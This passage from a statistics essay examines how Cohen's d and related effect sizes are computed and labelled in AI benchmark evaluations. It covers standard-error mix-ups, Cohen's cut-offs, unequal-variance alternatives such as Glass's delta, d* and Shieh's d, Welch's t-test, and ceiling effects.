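The p-values provide a separate check, which readers can use on many papers. For two groups of n scores each, t = d × √(n/2). Here n is 200, so t is ten times d. Gemini Flash Lite's reported d of 1.70 would mean a t of 17, and a gap that large practically never happens by chance. But Dwivedi and Soni tested the gap by shuffling predictions between the two conditions, and got a p-value of 0.23. The recalculated d of 0.12 gives a t of 1.2 and a p-value of about 0.22. For GPT-4o-mini, the reported d implies a t of 21, while the recalculated one gives a p-value of about 0.12, the same as in the study. (The formula treats the two sets of scores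 as independent, although the articles were the same. Treating 1.70 as a paired d would make the conflict worse, with a t of 24.)

This check only works for modest effects, because a p-value reported as below 0.0001, like the one for Llama 3.1 8B, is as compatible with a t of 8 as with a t of 110. EQUATOR passes the check, since its paired d of 2.85 over nine models gives t = 2.85 × √9 = 8.5, which matches its p-value of below 0.0001. EQUATOR's d is therefore arithmetically correct, and the only problem is how readers interpret it.

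An SE may have ended up in the denominator because the available F1 scores came from a bootstrap. The formula that Dwivedi and Soni print is the usual one, with a pooled SD of scores for individual articles. But F1 is calculated for a whole set of articles, so there is no obvious list of 200 F1 scores to take an SD of. They did have 10,000 F1 scores per condition from the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws 200 articles at random from the original 200, with repeats allowed, and recalculates F1 each time. The SD of those 10,000 scores estimates the SE of F1, and dividing by it would produce numbers like the reported ones. This explanation is inferred from the published figures, and the study's code would show whether it is correct.

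Whatever its cause, the error would change how readers interpret the table. Gemini's d of 1.70 is very large by the study's cutoff of 1.2, but the text describes the same gain as modest and statistically insignificant. The finding about Llama 3.1 8B doesn't depend on d, since a 34-point improvement on 200 articles is large and clearly not noise.

Studies in other fields have also divided by the standard error (SE) instead of the SD. *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility*, a review of errors in strength-training research, describes an effect size of 14.1 for an improvement in squats from 123 to 148 kg. That figure used the SE of 1.7 kg, and using the SD of 7.7 kg gives 3.1. Sandercock (2024), in *The Standard Error/Standard Deviation Mix-Up*, reports that the same review traced about 60% of effect sizes above 3 to this mistake. Sandercock also rechecked a widely cited analysis of whether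 recreational football improves fitness. Nine of its 16 effect sizes had an SE in the denominator, and correcting them cut the combined effect from 1.43 to 0.54. Most of the nine looked plausible, so a reader who questioned only values above 3 would have missed them.

### Gains and losses behind one average

Even with a sensible denominator, d is based on the average gap, and very different changes can produce the same average. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) compared older and newer versions of two small models on 2,000 multiple-choice items from MMLU-Pro, covering physics, law, psychology and economics. Each model answered each item ten times, which gave it an accuracy on every item. Llama 3.1 8B beat Llama 3 8B by 1.6 percentage points, and Qwen3 8B beat Qwen 2.5 7B by 2.8. With the standard deviation taken across single answers, these gaps are d = 0.03 and d = 0.06.

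Cacioli identified the items that had really changed with a method clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has improved by more than measurement error would explain. The method is to divide the change in an item's accuracy by the standard error of that change, and to count the change as reliable if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Between the two Qwen models, 306 items reliably improved and 254 reliably got worse. The median change among these 560 items was 90 percentage points, so many items went from almost always wrong to almost always right, or the reverse. Most of these changes cancelled out, leaving a gain of 2.8 points.

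The Llama pair also shows movement in both directions, but Cacioli's percentages for it are inconsistent. Some imply 426 reliably changed items and others imply 591.

Some of the pattern is unsurprising, because items that a model always gets wrong can only improve and items that it always gets right can only get worse. Cacioli also shuffled the version labels to estimate the range of counts that chance could produce. The number of Qwen items that got worse, 254, was within that range, while the number that improved was slightly above it. Among the items that changed, Qwen3 had a net loss in law and net gains in the other three subjects, while Llama 3.1 had its losses in physics. Both pairs of models are small, and larger models may behave differently.

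Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, found similar cancelling when they reworded questions without changing their meaning. Llama 3 70B's accuracy on a set of factual questions fell only from 37% to 33%. They measured the change for each question with h, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The changes averaged −0.04, but their average size, ignoring direction, was 0.15.

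Unlike the ordinary d, the paired d can distinguish some of these cases. If Qwen3 had become 2.8 points more accurate on every item, the differences would have had almost no spread and the paired d would have been very large. Instead, accuracy on the 652 items that Cacioli could analyse changed by an average of 67 points in one direction or the other. Those changes alone put the SD of the differences across all 2,000 items at 38 points or more, so the paired d is at most about 0.07. A paired d that small could also come from a model that had hardly changed but gave very inconsistent answers, so an evaluator has to count the items that improved and the items that got worse to tell which happened.

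## Where "small", "medium" and "large" come from

Bernard and colleagues called their d of 2.85 very large on Cohen's scale, which has only three labels, small (0.2), medium (0.5) and large (0.8). Cohen devised the scale for calculating statistical power, which requires an assumption about the true effect. In his 1962 survey of psychology articles he could not know the true effects, so he assumed three sizes. According to *READER'S DIGEST*, an online summary of the survey, he took 2,088 tests of theoretically important hypotheses from 70 articles and calculated the power of each for a small, a medium and a large effect, ignoring the effect that the study had measured.

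For a difference between two averages, the 1962 values were 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Cohen changed them to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in his 1969 handbook and kept them in later editions. In 1992 he explained that he meant a medium effect to be one that a careful observer could probably see with the naked eye. On an IQ test with an SD of 15, a medium difference is 7.5 points. He set small noticeably below medium, but not so low as to be trivial, and set large as far above medium as small was below it. He admitted that he had chosen the values subjectively.

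The handbook illustrates the three sizes with the heights of teenage girls, which have an SD of about two inches. The average difference is about half an inch between girls of 15 and 16 (small), about an inch between 14 and 18 (medium), and a little over an inch and a half between 13 and 18 (large).

Cohen recommended the values "only when no better basis for estimating the index is available". This advice was about planning a study, when the researcher has to guess the effect size. The guess matters because detecting a small effect takes about 15 times as many people per group as detecting a large one. After the study, the researcher has a measured d and no longer needs to guess. But in 1992 Cohen also offered the labels as a way to convey what a given value of d means, and that is how most papers now use them.

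### Arguments about the labels

One argument for keeping the conventions is that they are widely known, so a reader who has never seen a particular questionnaire can still recognize a d of 0.5 as a medium effect. Fixed cut-offs also prevent researchers from choosing ones that flatter their results. Cohen noted that later surveys had found his medium effect to be close to the average effect in various fields. *Benchmarks*, a chapter of an online guide to effect sizes, accepts the labels as a loose aid to communication but warns against treating them as judgments of importance.

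The average effect varies between reviews, however. *Beyond small, medium, or large*, an editorial by Bakker, Cai and other editors of mathematics education journals, lists averages from successive reviews of education research. A 1993 review found an average of 0.5, which is Cohen's medium. A 2012 review of 124 randomized trials found 0.28, and a 2019 review of 141 trials found 0.06, which is below Cohen's small.

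Effect sizes also depend on study design. One review that Bakker and colleagues cite found an average d of 0.38 in studies with up to 100 participants and 0.11 in studies with more than 2,000. Effects were also about twice as large when researchers wrote their own tests. Bakker and colleagues therefore think that a d of 0.15 might be impressive for a short, cheap intervention in a large randomized trial, while a d of 1.5 might be disappointing for a small group that practised one skill intensively and then took a researcher-written test of it.

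Some psychologists have replaced Cohen's numbers with cut-offs taken from the effects published in their own field. In clinical psychology, a review of 54 meta-analyses (studies that combine earlier studies) gave 0.25, 0.41 and 0.70 for small, medium and large. A similar analysis in social psychology gave 0.15, 0.36 and 0.65. A d of 0.7 is below Cohen's cut-off for large but counts as large in both fields. Unlike Cohen's, these cut-offs show whether a result is unusual for its field.

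Panzarella, Beribisky and Cribbie (2021), in *Denouncing the use of field-specific effect size distributions to inform magnitude*, argue that this approach has no valid rationale either, partly because an unusual effect need not be important. The correlation between taking aspirin and avoiding death from a heart attack is only 0.02, yet aspirin saves many lives. A school reading programme had a very large effect by the usual guidelines, but a later independent study found its pupils doing badly compared with a control group. Published effects also tend to be too large, because journals prefer significant results, so cut-offs based on them are too high.

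Panzarella and colleagues identified five articles that proposed such cut-offs and classified the papers citing three of them. Of the peer-reviewed papers, 323 (62.5%) applied the proposed cut-offs directly to their own results. The stated total is 686 citations, but the counts for the three articles add up to 558. Even so, direct use was by far the most common reason for citing the three articles.

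Their objection is convincing when judging whether an effect matters, but weaker when planning a study, which is what Cohen's values were for. Past effects in the same field are a better basis for guessing the effect size than Cohen's medium value of 0.5, as long as the researcher allows for inflation in those effects. Panzarella and colleagues themselves say it is important to know how large effects usually are in a discipline.

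Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, propose judging an effect by comparing it with well-understood effects or by its concrete consequences, including those that build up over time. They consider a correlation of 0.05 very small for explaining a single event but potentially consequential in the "not-very-long run". With two groups of equal size, that correlation corresponds to a d of 0.1, half of Cohen's value for a small effect. They still call a correlation of 0.3 (d = 0.63) large, and suspect that a correlation of 0.4 (d = 0.87) or more in psychology is usually a gross overestimate.

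A more radical objection is to dividing by an SD at all. Caldwell and Vigotsky (2020), in *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science*, cite the statistician John Tukey, who wrote in 1969 that "only bad reasons seem to come to mind" for preferring correlations to measures in the original units. They also cite epidemiologists who object that standardized measures depend heavily on the variance in the sample, and so on the study's design. Caldwell and Vigotsky still see a use for d in combining studies that used different scales, but they recommend avoiding default labels and judging effects in raw units where possible. A fall of 5 mmHg in blood pressure can be very important or trivial depending on the patients, and a doctor can't tell which from d alone. Unlike Panzarella and colleagues, Caldwell and Vigotsky consider cut-offs made for one research area an improvement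 on Cohen's.

### How AI papers use the labels

AI researchers have mostly copied the labels without this debate. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* lists 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 as "interpretation guidelines" in an appendix, and its main text treats a d above 0.5 as "substantial divergence" between two models. The scores are type-token ratios, the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words. For every pair of models, d was between 0.08 and 0.19 in English and between 0.66 and 1.49 in languages such as Bemba and Aymara. The contrast is clear without a cut-off, and the paper doesn't explain why 0.5 should mark a substantial difference in vocabulary.

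Other papers have extended the scale upwards. *Benchmarks* traces "very large" for a d of 1.2 and "huge" for 2.0 to a 2009 article by the statistician Shlomo Sawilowsky. Dwivedi and Soni, whose table included the d of 10.98, also counted effects as very large from 1.2. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* lists anything above 1.5 as very large and describes its thresholds as conventional. It also labels values below 0.2 small, whereas Cohen used 0.2 itself to represent a small effect.

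The choice of cut-off changes the labels in that study. For each of 18 models, the researchers compared two groups of questions: those where the model's most probable first token (a word or piece of a word) belonged to a wrong answer, and those the model answered correctly. They measured the highest probability that the model gave to any token that could start the right answer. This probability was lower in the first group for all 18 models, and the size of d ranged from 1.01 to 4.30. Twelve of the 18 differences count as very large if the cut-off is 1.5, and 17 do if it is 1.2.

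Part of the difference comes from how the researchers formed the groups. If a wrong token is the most probable one, no right token can have a probability above 50%, but there is no such limit when the model is correct. Cohen's labels were for comparisons such as the heights of girls of two different ages, where height plays no part in deciding who is in which group.

*The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026) uses "small" as a cutoff. It compared 18 models from six AI developers on 18 behavioural scales, such as how readily a model defers to authority. Each model filled a blank in a short passage by choosing among five options that ranked from 1 to 5 on the scale. Bosnjakovic reported a difference between two developers only if d was at least 0.2 and the p-value was below 0.05 after Holm's correction, which makes the test stricter when there are many comparisons.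 Of 230 pairs, 79 met both criteria. The largest d was 0.765, between Meta and OpenAI on how defensively their models treated the question of AI consciousness.

The rule sensibly screens out gaps that are statistically significant but small. Each developer has several hundred scores, so even a gap of 0.10 points on the five-point scale can be significant. The published averages for deference to authority imply an SD of about 0.73 points, so a 0.10-point gap has a d of 0.14, which is below the threshold. The smallest gap that passes is about 0.15 points. Bosnjakovic set the threshold in advance but gives no argument that a gap of 0.15 points matters and one of 0.10 doesn't.

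A measured d of 0.2 also doesn't establish that the true d is at least 0.2. With about 525 scores per developer (three models and 175 items), the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.08 to 0.32. The uncertainty is larger if you want to generalize to a developer's other models, because the audit includes only three or four from each. Bosnjakovic points out that scores from the same model are correlated, which makes the p-values too small, and gives this as the main reason for relying on effect size. But d also depends on the choice of models. Without one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, Meta moves from last place to third among five developers on two of the scales.

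### Do Cohen's reasons apply to benchmark items?

Cohen based his labels on what an observer could notice and on the effects that behavioural scientists usually find, both of which concern differences among people. He also defined d using the SD within a population. The SD of girls' heights is a property of the girls, whereas the SD of benchmark scores depends partly on which items the benchmark includes. Suppose two models are 6 points apart on a set of graded tasks and both have an SD of 12, so d is 0.5, a medium effect. If the tasks had covered a wider range of difficulty, the SD might have been 30, and the same 6-point lead would give a d of 0.2, a small effect.

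The naked-eye test is also hard to apply. Cohen's examples of a small difference between two proportions include 80% against 87%. Someone who asks two models with those scores ten questions each would get, on average, 8 right answers from one and 8.7 from the other, and would probably notice no difference. A company that sends a million requests would get 70,000 fewer errors from the better model.

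The labels don't match typical AI results either. The seven-point gap in Cohen's example barely counts as small, and neighbours on a leaderboard are usually closer. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lead in the ranking by Zhou and colleagues is well below small when d uses the SD across items, but huge on the extended scale when d uses the SD across runs, so the label mostly depends on which SD the evaluator used. The labels have even less basis for a paired d, and Caldwell and Vigotsky ask how much consistency would count as large.

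Near the top of the scale, small effects can have large consequences. A rise from 95% to 99% correct counts as barely more than small, although it removes four errors in five. Funder and Ozer's point about accumulation applies to agents, which have to get many steps right in a row. Suppose one agent gets each step right 95% of the time and another 99%, a single mistake ruins the task, and mistakes are independent. On a 50-step task, the first succeeds 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰) and the second 61% (0.99⁵⁰). Scored by whole tasks, the agents differ by a d of 1.3, which is very large by Sawilowsky's cut-off. Real agents can sometimes notice and fix their mistakes, which would narrow the gap.

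### A threshold for one benchmark

An evaluator can compare a gap with familiar gaps on the same benchmark, as some education researchers do with test scores. *Benchmarks* summarizes work by Carolyn Hill and colleagues, who calculated how much American pupils normally improve in a year. In reading, the gain is a d of 0.97 between first and second grade but only 0.06 between the last two grades of high school. A teaching method with a d of 0.10 therefore equals about a tenth of a year's progress for the youngest pupils and more than a year and a half's for the oldest. For a language model, an evaluator could compare the gap with the gain from the developer's previous release to its current one, or with the distance to a human expert's score. These comparisons show whether a gap is unusual but, as Panzarella and colleagues would object, not whether it matters.

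For that, researchers need what *Benchmarks* calls the smallest effect size of interest. In medicine, a common version is the smallest improvement that patients notice as a benefit. Similarly, an evaluator could ask users to compare two models' work without knowing which model produced it, and find the score gap at which they start to prefer one. Other methods are asking a group of experts to agree on a value and weighing costs against benefits. *Benchmarks* recommends combining several methods.

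The cost method is easy to apply when failures have a price. Suppose the better of two coding models costs 30 cents more per task, and each failed task takes $15 of an engineer's time to repair. The better model pays for itself if it solves at least two more tasks in every hundred, since 0.30/15 = 0.02. If the models solve about 80% of tasks, the SD is 40 percentage points and the threshold is a d of 0.05, a quarter of Cohen's "small". If a failure costs $150 instead, the threshold is 0.2 percentage points, or a d of 0.005. One benchmark can therefore have several thresholds, depending on what people use the model for.

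The evaluator should set the threshold before seeing the results, and should have some evidence that a two-point lead on the benchmark means a lead of about two points on the company's own tasks. The whole confidence interval also has to be above the threshold. Suppose two models score 80% and 85%, each on its own set of 1,000 items. The lead is 5 points, with an interval from 1.7 to 8.3, so the true lead could be below the 2 points that justify the price. With 2,000 items each and the same scores, the interval is 2.6 to 7.4, and the company can buy the better model with some confidence.

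## Two models with very different standard deviations

The pooled SD makes sense when both groups have about the same spread. Suppose that a judge grades every run of a long agent task from 0 to 100, and that one model is steady while the other is erratic. The steady model averages 72 with an SD of 5, and the erratic one averages 60 with an SD of 20. To keep sampling error out of the way, assume that every sample reproduces these figures exactly. Assume also that the scores are normal. (A true bell curve would put about 2% of the erratic model's scores above 100, which is close enough.)

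If the evaluator runs each model 50 times, the pooled variance is (25 + 400)/2 = 212.5, the pooled SD is 14.6, and d = 12/14.6 = 0.82. Dividing the 12-point lead by the erratic model's SD of 20 gives 0.60, and dividing it by the steady model's SD of 5 gives 2.4. On the extended version of Cohen's scale, the lead is medium (0.60), large (0.82) or huge (2.4), depending on which SD is used.

### How the number of runs changes the pooled d

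Suppose the erratic model is expensive, so the evaluator runs it only 10 times and runs the steady model 90 times. The pooled formula weights each variance by the number of scores minus one. The steady model's variance of 25 gets 89/98, or 91%, of the weight, and the erratic model's variance of 400 gets the other 9%. The pooled variance is then 59.4, the pooled SD is 7.7, and d = 1.56. With 10 steady and 90 erratic runs, the weights swap, the pooled SD is 19.1, and d = 0.63. So d depends on how the evaluator divides the runs, even when each model's mean and SD stay the same.

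The weighting assumes that both samples estimate the same SD. Here they estimate two different SDs, 5 and 20, so giving the larger sample more weight only moves the pooled SD towards that sample's value. Collecting more data at the same ratio doesn't help. With 9,000 runs of the steady model and 1,000 of the erratic one, d would still be about 1.5.

Zhou, Ren and Brooks (2023), in *Which Effect Size Calculation is the Best*, tabulated how the pooled d changes when 120 scores are split in different ways between two groups. In one case, the averages are 0.5 apart and the SDs are 1 and 4. The pooled d is 0.27 if the group with the smaller SD has 100 of the scores and 0.14 if it has 20. So two papers could report the same averages and SDs for the same pair of models, but values of d that differ by about a factor of two, because they had different numbers of scores for each model.

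Equal sample sizes solve this problem, but d then barely depends on how consistent the steady model is. The pooled variance is the average of the two variances, so it is at least half of the larger one. The pooled SD is therefore at least the larger SD divided by √2, and d can't exceed √2 times the value obtained with the larger SD. In the example, the limit is 1.41 × 0.60 = 0.85. If the steady model's SD fell from 5 to 1, d would rise only from 0.82 to 0.85, and it would still be 0.85 if the model scored exactly 72 every time.

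For someone who uses the models, the difference in their SDs, which d doesn't show, can matter more than the difference in their averages. The steady model scores below 50 about once in 200,000 runs, and the erratic one in 31% of runs. If both models kept their averages but had an SD of 14.6 each, d would still be 0.82, but the better model would score below 50 in about 7% of runs.

### Glass's delta, d* and Shieh's d

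Statisticians have proposed several other denominators for unequal SDs. One option is the SD of a single group, normally the control group:

Glass's delta = (M₁ − M₂) / s_control

The control group's SD is preferred because a treatment can change the spread of the scores as well as their average. Cumming (2013), in *Cohen's d needs to be readily interpretable*, argues that the denominator should be the SD of a population that readers can picture. In his example, a sect's average IQ differs by 5 points from that of the general population, and the SDs are 7.5 in the sect and 15 in the population. He would report 5/15 = 0.33, since people normally judge an IQ against the general population. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* (2026) adds that when several treatments share one control group, dividing by that group's SD puts all of them on one scale. The same reason applies when an evaluator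 compares five prompts with a model's default behaviour.

The method is much less helpful when neither model is an obvious baseline. The evaluator can then report either 0.60 or 2.4, and might be tempted to choose after seeing both. Shieh (2013), in *Confidence intervals and sample size calculations for the standardized mean difference*, objects that the other group's SD has no influence on the result, and that reporting both versions leaves readers unsure which to believe. The estimate is also less precise because the denominator uses only one group's scores.

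The second option replaces the weighted average of the variances with a plain one:

d* = (M₁ − M₂) / √( (s₁² + s₂²)/2 )

For the steady and erratic models, d* is 0.82 no matter how the evaluator divides the runs between them. Zhou, Ren and Brooks point out that Cohen's handbook recommended the denominator used in d* for unequal SDs. When the sample sizes are equal, d* and the pooled d are identical, so many published values of d are already d*. Whatever the ratio of sample sizes, d* is at most √2 times the d calculated with the larger SD.

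Like d, d* comes out slightly too large in small samples. The corrected version is g*, which is approximately

g* = d* × (1 − 3/(4ν − 1))

where

ν = (n₁ − 1)(n₂ − 1)(s₁² + s₂²)² / [ (n₂ − 1)s₁⁴ + (n₁ − 1)s₂⁴ ]

The degrees of freedom, ν, measure how much information the data give about the denominator. With ten runs of each model, ν is about 10, although the ordinary Hedges correction would use 18. The erratic model's variance makes up most of the denominator, so the precision of the estimate depends mainly on that model's ten runs. The correction factor is 0.92, and g* = 0.76. Another 80 runs of the steady model would leave ν at about 10, while another 80 runs of the erratic model would raise it to 97.

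Shieh's d, which builds on work by Elena Kulinskaya and Robert Staudte, has a denominator that includes each group's share of the scores:

Shieh's d = (M₁ − M₂) / √( s₁²/q₁ + s₂²/q₂ )

Here q₁ and q₂ are each group's share of the scores, so both are 0.5 when the samples are the same size. When the SDs differ, the uncertainty of the gap between the averages depends on how the scores are split between the groups, so Shieh concludes that a proper standardized effect size has to depend on the split too. Multiplying Shieh's d by √N gives the t statistic of Welch's test, the usual significance test for groups with unequal SDs.

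| Measure | 50 steady, 50 erratic | 90 steady, 10 erratic | 10 steady, 90 erratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled d | 0.82 | 1.56 | 0.63 |
| Glass's delta, erratic model's SD | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Glass's delta, steady model's SD | 2.40 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| d* | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Shieh's d | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.46 |

Cumming considers the dependence on the split a fatal flaw for an effect size. For the IQ example, Shieh's d is 0.211 with 15 people in each group, 0.181 with 10 from the general population and 20 from the sect, and 0.222 with 20 and 10. The objection is especially strong for benchmarks, where the split usually reflects only what the runs cost. Shieh's d is also half of the ordinary d when the SDs and the sample sizes are equal, so readers who know Cohen's d will misjudge it. *Effect sizes of the differences between means without assuming variance equality* (Aoki, 2020) proposes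 a variant of Shieh's d that equals d* when the sample sizes are equal. It still depends on the split, and for the two unequal splits in the table it is 0.63 and 1.52, roughly the pooled values in reverse order.

Delacre and colleagues report that the psychologists Grissom and Kim objected to d* on the grounds that the average of two variances is the variance of an artificial population. Neither model in the example has an SD of 14.6, so a lead of 0.82 such SDs is hard to picture. Shieh adds that the plain average of the variances matches the variance of the gap only when the samples are the same size, and suspects that people use it mainly because they can't decide between the two SDs.

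### What 0.82 means when the scores are normal

The complaint about an artificial population has a partial answer. The difference between random runs of the steady and erratic models averages 12 points and has a variance of 25 + 400 = 425, so its SD is 20.6. The steady model therefore scores higher with probability Φ(12/20.6) = Φ(0.58), or 72%.

The SD of the difference between two random runs, one from each model, is 20.6. The sum of the variances is twice their average, so this SD is exactly √2 times the denominator of d*. For normal scores, the probability of superiority is therefore Φ(d*/√2), the same formula as for models with equal SDs. The denominator of d* is thus directly related to the spread of differences between real runs, even though the population behind it may be artificial.

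The formula for converting d to a win probability doesn't work for the pooled d when the sample sizes are unequal. It would imply that the steady model wins 86% of the time if d is 1.56, and 67% if d is 0.63.

The other readings of d don't hold when the SDs are unequal. With equal SDs, Φ(d) gives both the share of A's scores above B's average and the share of B's scores below A's average. Here 99% of the steady model's runs score above the erratic model's average of 60, which is 2.4 of the steady model's SDs below 72. But only 73% of the erratic model's runs score below 72, which is 0.6 of its own SDs above 60. Φ(0.82) is 79%, which matches neither share. The usual formula for the overlap of the two curves, 2Φ(−d/2), gives 68%, but the true overlap is 36%.

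The two bell curves also cross twice, at about 64 and 82. The erratic model scores above 82 in 14% of its runs, against 2% for the steady model. A user who can run a task five times and keep the best result would get 83 on average from the erratic model and 78 from the steady one. No version of d measures this advantage, because they all start from the gap between the averages. A reader can calculate it from both averages and both SDs if the scores are roughly normal.

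### Delacre and colleagues' simulations

An evaluator never knows the true averages and SDs, so it also matters how well each measure can be estimated from a sample. Delacre and colleagues tested this in 2021 by simulating data from populations whose averages and SDs they had set. The averages differed by 1, 2, 3 or 4 points. The first group always had an SD of 1, and the second had an SD of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 or 10. Each group had 20, 50 or 100 scores. They ran all 252 combinations with four shapes of distribution, for a total of 1,008 scenarios, and generated 100,000 datasets for each.

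One of the shapes was normal. They gave the other three heavy tails, matching the 99th percentile in a review of 1,567 distributions from 194 psychology and education studies. Of these three, one was symmetrical, one moderately skewed to the left and one strongly skewed to the right. They then compared five estimates, all with a small-sample correction: the pooled g, Glass's delta with either group's SD, Shieh's d, and g*.

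With normal scores, every estimate was close to its target on average, and the worst was off by 2.7%. The estimates got worse as the scores became less normal, and the differences between the measures then mattered more:

- Glass's delta sometimes did better than g* and Shieh's d and sometimes much worse. Its performance depended on the sample ratio, the SD ratio and the skew together, so a researcher can't know in advance which to expect.
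- Shieh's d did about as well as g* when the groups were of similar size. When one group was much larger, its bias grew, and adding scores to only one group could make the estimate worse.
- g* improved with more data in every scenario. When the SDs were equal and the samples were not, the pooled g was slightly better.

Skewed scores are a problem for Glass's delta because they make the sampling errors in a model's average and SD correlated. Suppose a model has a few extremely high scores and its SD is the denominator. If a sample happens to include one of those scores, its average and SD are both too high. When the model is ahead, the gap and the denominator are then both too large, and the errors partly cancel. When it is behind, the gap is too small and the denominator too large, so both errors shrink delta.

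Delacre and colleagues recommend g* because it doesn't assume equal SDs, always improves with more data, stays the same when the sample ratio changes, and can be read the same way as Hedges's g, though this last reason is only partly right given the overlap figures above. They also recommend reporting it with a confidence interval, and provide an R package and a web app that calculate both from means, SDs and sample sizes.

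The pooled g had little bias even when the SDs and sample sizes were both unequal. Delacre and colleagues explain that the true pooled value shifts with the sample ratio in the same way as the estimate, so comparing the two can't reveal the distortion described above. They therefore left the pooled g out of their ranking for unequal SDs. *The accuracy of effect-size estimates under normals and contaminated normals in meta-analysis* (2019) ranked it and found Hedges's g the least biased under unequal variances, ahead of Cohen's d and Glass's delta. In simulations by Zhou, Ren and Brooks, the ranking depended on which value they took as the truth. The pooled d and g were the least biased when it was the pooled value, and d* was when it was the value based on the plain average of the variances.

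Zhou, Ren and Brooks also call Glass's delta the most precise estimate because it had the smallest typical error. They describe it as using the control group's SD, which was 1. The averages were 0.5 apart, so dividing by 1 would have given an average estimate of about 0.5, but their bias figures imply about 0.13. They seem to have divided by the other group's SD, which was 4. Dividing by a larger number shrinks both the estimate and its errors, so the small error isn't good evidence for Glass's delta.

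Delacre and colleagues caution that their ranking only compares the measures with one another, under extreme but realistic conditions in which they expected none to be robust. So on a benchmark with very skewed scores, g* is probably the safest of these measures, but it can still be far from the true value.

### The geometric version of 2026

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric standardized mean difference and its application to meta-analysis*, propose a denominator based on multiplying the SDs rather than averaging the variances. With equal weights, it is √(s₁ × s₂), the geometric mean of the two SDs. For the steady and erratic models, this is √(5 × 20) = 10, which gives an effect size of 1.2. That is half of one version of Glass's delta (2.4) and twice the other (0.6). The geometric version is never smaller than d*, and the two are equal when the SDs are equal.

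Their main argument is that d* has no exactly unbiased estimate, and they found that its usual confidence intervals miss the true value more often than they should. The geometric version has an exact correction for bias, and its intervals contained the true value close to the intended 95% of the time in simulations with a million datasets per setting. The smallest groups in their comparison with g* had 10 scores, and the flaws of g* are more visible there than in Delacre and colleagues' groups of 20 or more. They also argue that errors in a variance are naturally proportional, so an estimate ten times too small is as wrong as one ten times too large, and a geometric mean gives the two errors equal weight. That is a good reason to use a geometric mean for several estimates of one variance, but the steady and erratic models have two different variances.

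The geometric version gives the steadier model's consistency much more influence, and it can grow without limit as that model's SD shrinks. If the SD fell from 5 to 0.05, d* would rise from 0.82 to 0.85 and the geometric version from 1.2 to 12. Shi and colleagues show the effect on 37 real results on whether mental exercises improve older people's quality of life. In one result, with SDs of 0.76 and 0.04, switching to the geometric version raised the effect size from 3.44 to 10.5. The combined estimate rose from 0.93 to 1.35. An SD of 0.04 among 139 people might be a mistake, such as a standard error entered as an SD. A mistake of that kind would greatly inflate the geometric version but barely change d*.

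Shi and colleagues recommend their measure but concede that it is less intuitive than the ordinary d with equal SDs, and that the best weighting of the two SDs is an open question. The formula for the probability of superiority also doesn't work with their measure. Putting 1.2 into it gives 80%, but the true figure is 72%.

### Testing the gap is a separate problem

The ordinary t-test, called Student's t-test, also uses the pooled SD, so unequal SDs can distort its p-value. Welch's t-test keeps the two variances apart:

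t = (M₁ − M₂) / √( s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂ )

With 90 steady and 10 erratic runs, most of the uncertainty comes from the erratic model's average, whose SE is 20/√10 = 6.3 points. Student's test understates this uncertainty because it pools the two variances, and it gives t = 4.7 and p ≈ 0.00001. Welch's test keeps the variances separate and gives t = 1.9 and p = 0.09. With 10 steady and 90 erratic runs, Student's test overstates the uncertainty and gives p = 0.06, while Welch's gives p < 0.0001. With 50 runs each, both tests give t = 4.1.

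Lakens (2015), in *Always use Welch's t-test instead of Student's t-test*, simulated 50,000 studies in which the two groups had the same true mean. One group had 38 scores and an SD of 1.11, and the other had 22 scores and an SD of 1.84. Student's test gave a significant result in 8.4% of the studies instead of the intended 5%, while Welch's test stayed at 5%. Some textbooks advise checking first whether the SDs differ, but the standard check detected the difference in only 63% of these studies. Lakens therefore recommends always using Welch's test, which usually lowers power by only one or two percentage points when the SDs are equal.

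Balanced samples also protect Student's test, but they don't always give the most precise estimate for a fixed number of runs. With 100 runs in total, the gap between the steady and erratic models has a standard error of 2.9 points if each model gets 50 runs, and 2.5 points if the steady model gets 20 and the erratic model gets 80. An evaluator who uses Welch's test and d* can choose the 20/80 split without distorting the p-value or the effect size.

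Neither precaution determines which SD to use in the denominator. Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026), in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, looked for single neurons that medical language models depend on. They altered one neuron at a time and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer over the strongest wrong one fell. In AlphaMed-8B, they compared the neurons they had identified as important with randomly chosen ones on 500 questions from a medical benchmark. The SD of the fall across questions was 0.1994 for the important neurons and 0.0021 for the random ones, about 95 times smaller.

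Because of this difference, they used Welch's test and warned that Student's would produce far too many false positives. But with 500 scores in each group, both tests give the same t, 19.35, which leaves no doubt that there is a gap. For d, they kept the pooled SD. Their t and SDs imply a gap of about 0.17, which makes d about 1.22. Dividing by the larger SD would give 0.87. The pooled d is √2 times that, which is the limit it approaches as the smaller SD shrinks to zero, so the tiny variation among the random neurons has almost no effect on it.

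The random neurons are the natural control group here, so under Cumming's rule their SD would be the denominator, giving an effect size of 82.

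## Skewed scores and scores stuck near the minimum or maximum

The effect size of 82 for single neurons came from a tiny SD in the denominator. Tiny SDs can make d enormous, and they are common in AI evaluation because models often give the same answer repeatedly and scores can't go past the end of a scale, such as 100% correct or a product rating of 7 out of 7. A few extreme scores can instead shrink d to almost nothing or flip its sign.

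### Floors and ceilings

A test has a ceiling effect when some models are better than its maximum score can show. *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression with ceiling or floor* defines a ceiling effect as true scores above the maximum being recorded as the maximum, and a floor effect as true scores below the minimum being recorded as the minimum.

Suppose two models would average 110 and 95 on a test without an upper limit, both with an SD of 15, so d is 1. If the real test caps scores at 100 and the uncapped scores are normally distributed, the averages become 97.7 and 91.2 and the SDs become 5.4 and 10.4. The ceiling cuts the gap from 15 points to 6.5, and d falls to 0.79. So when both models are near the same limit, d tends to be too small.

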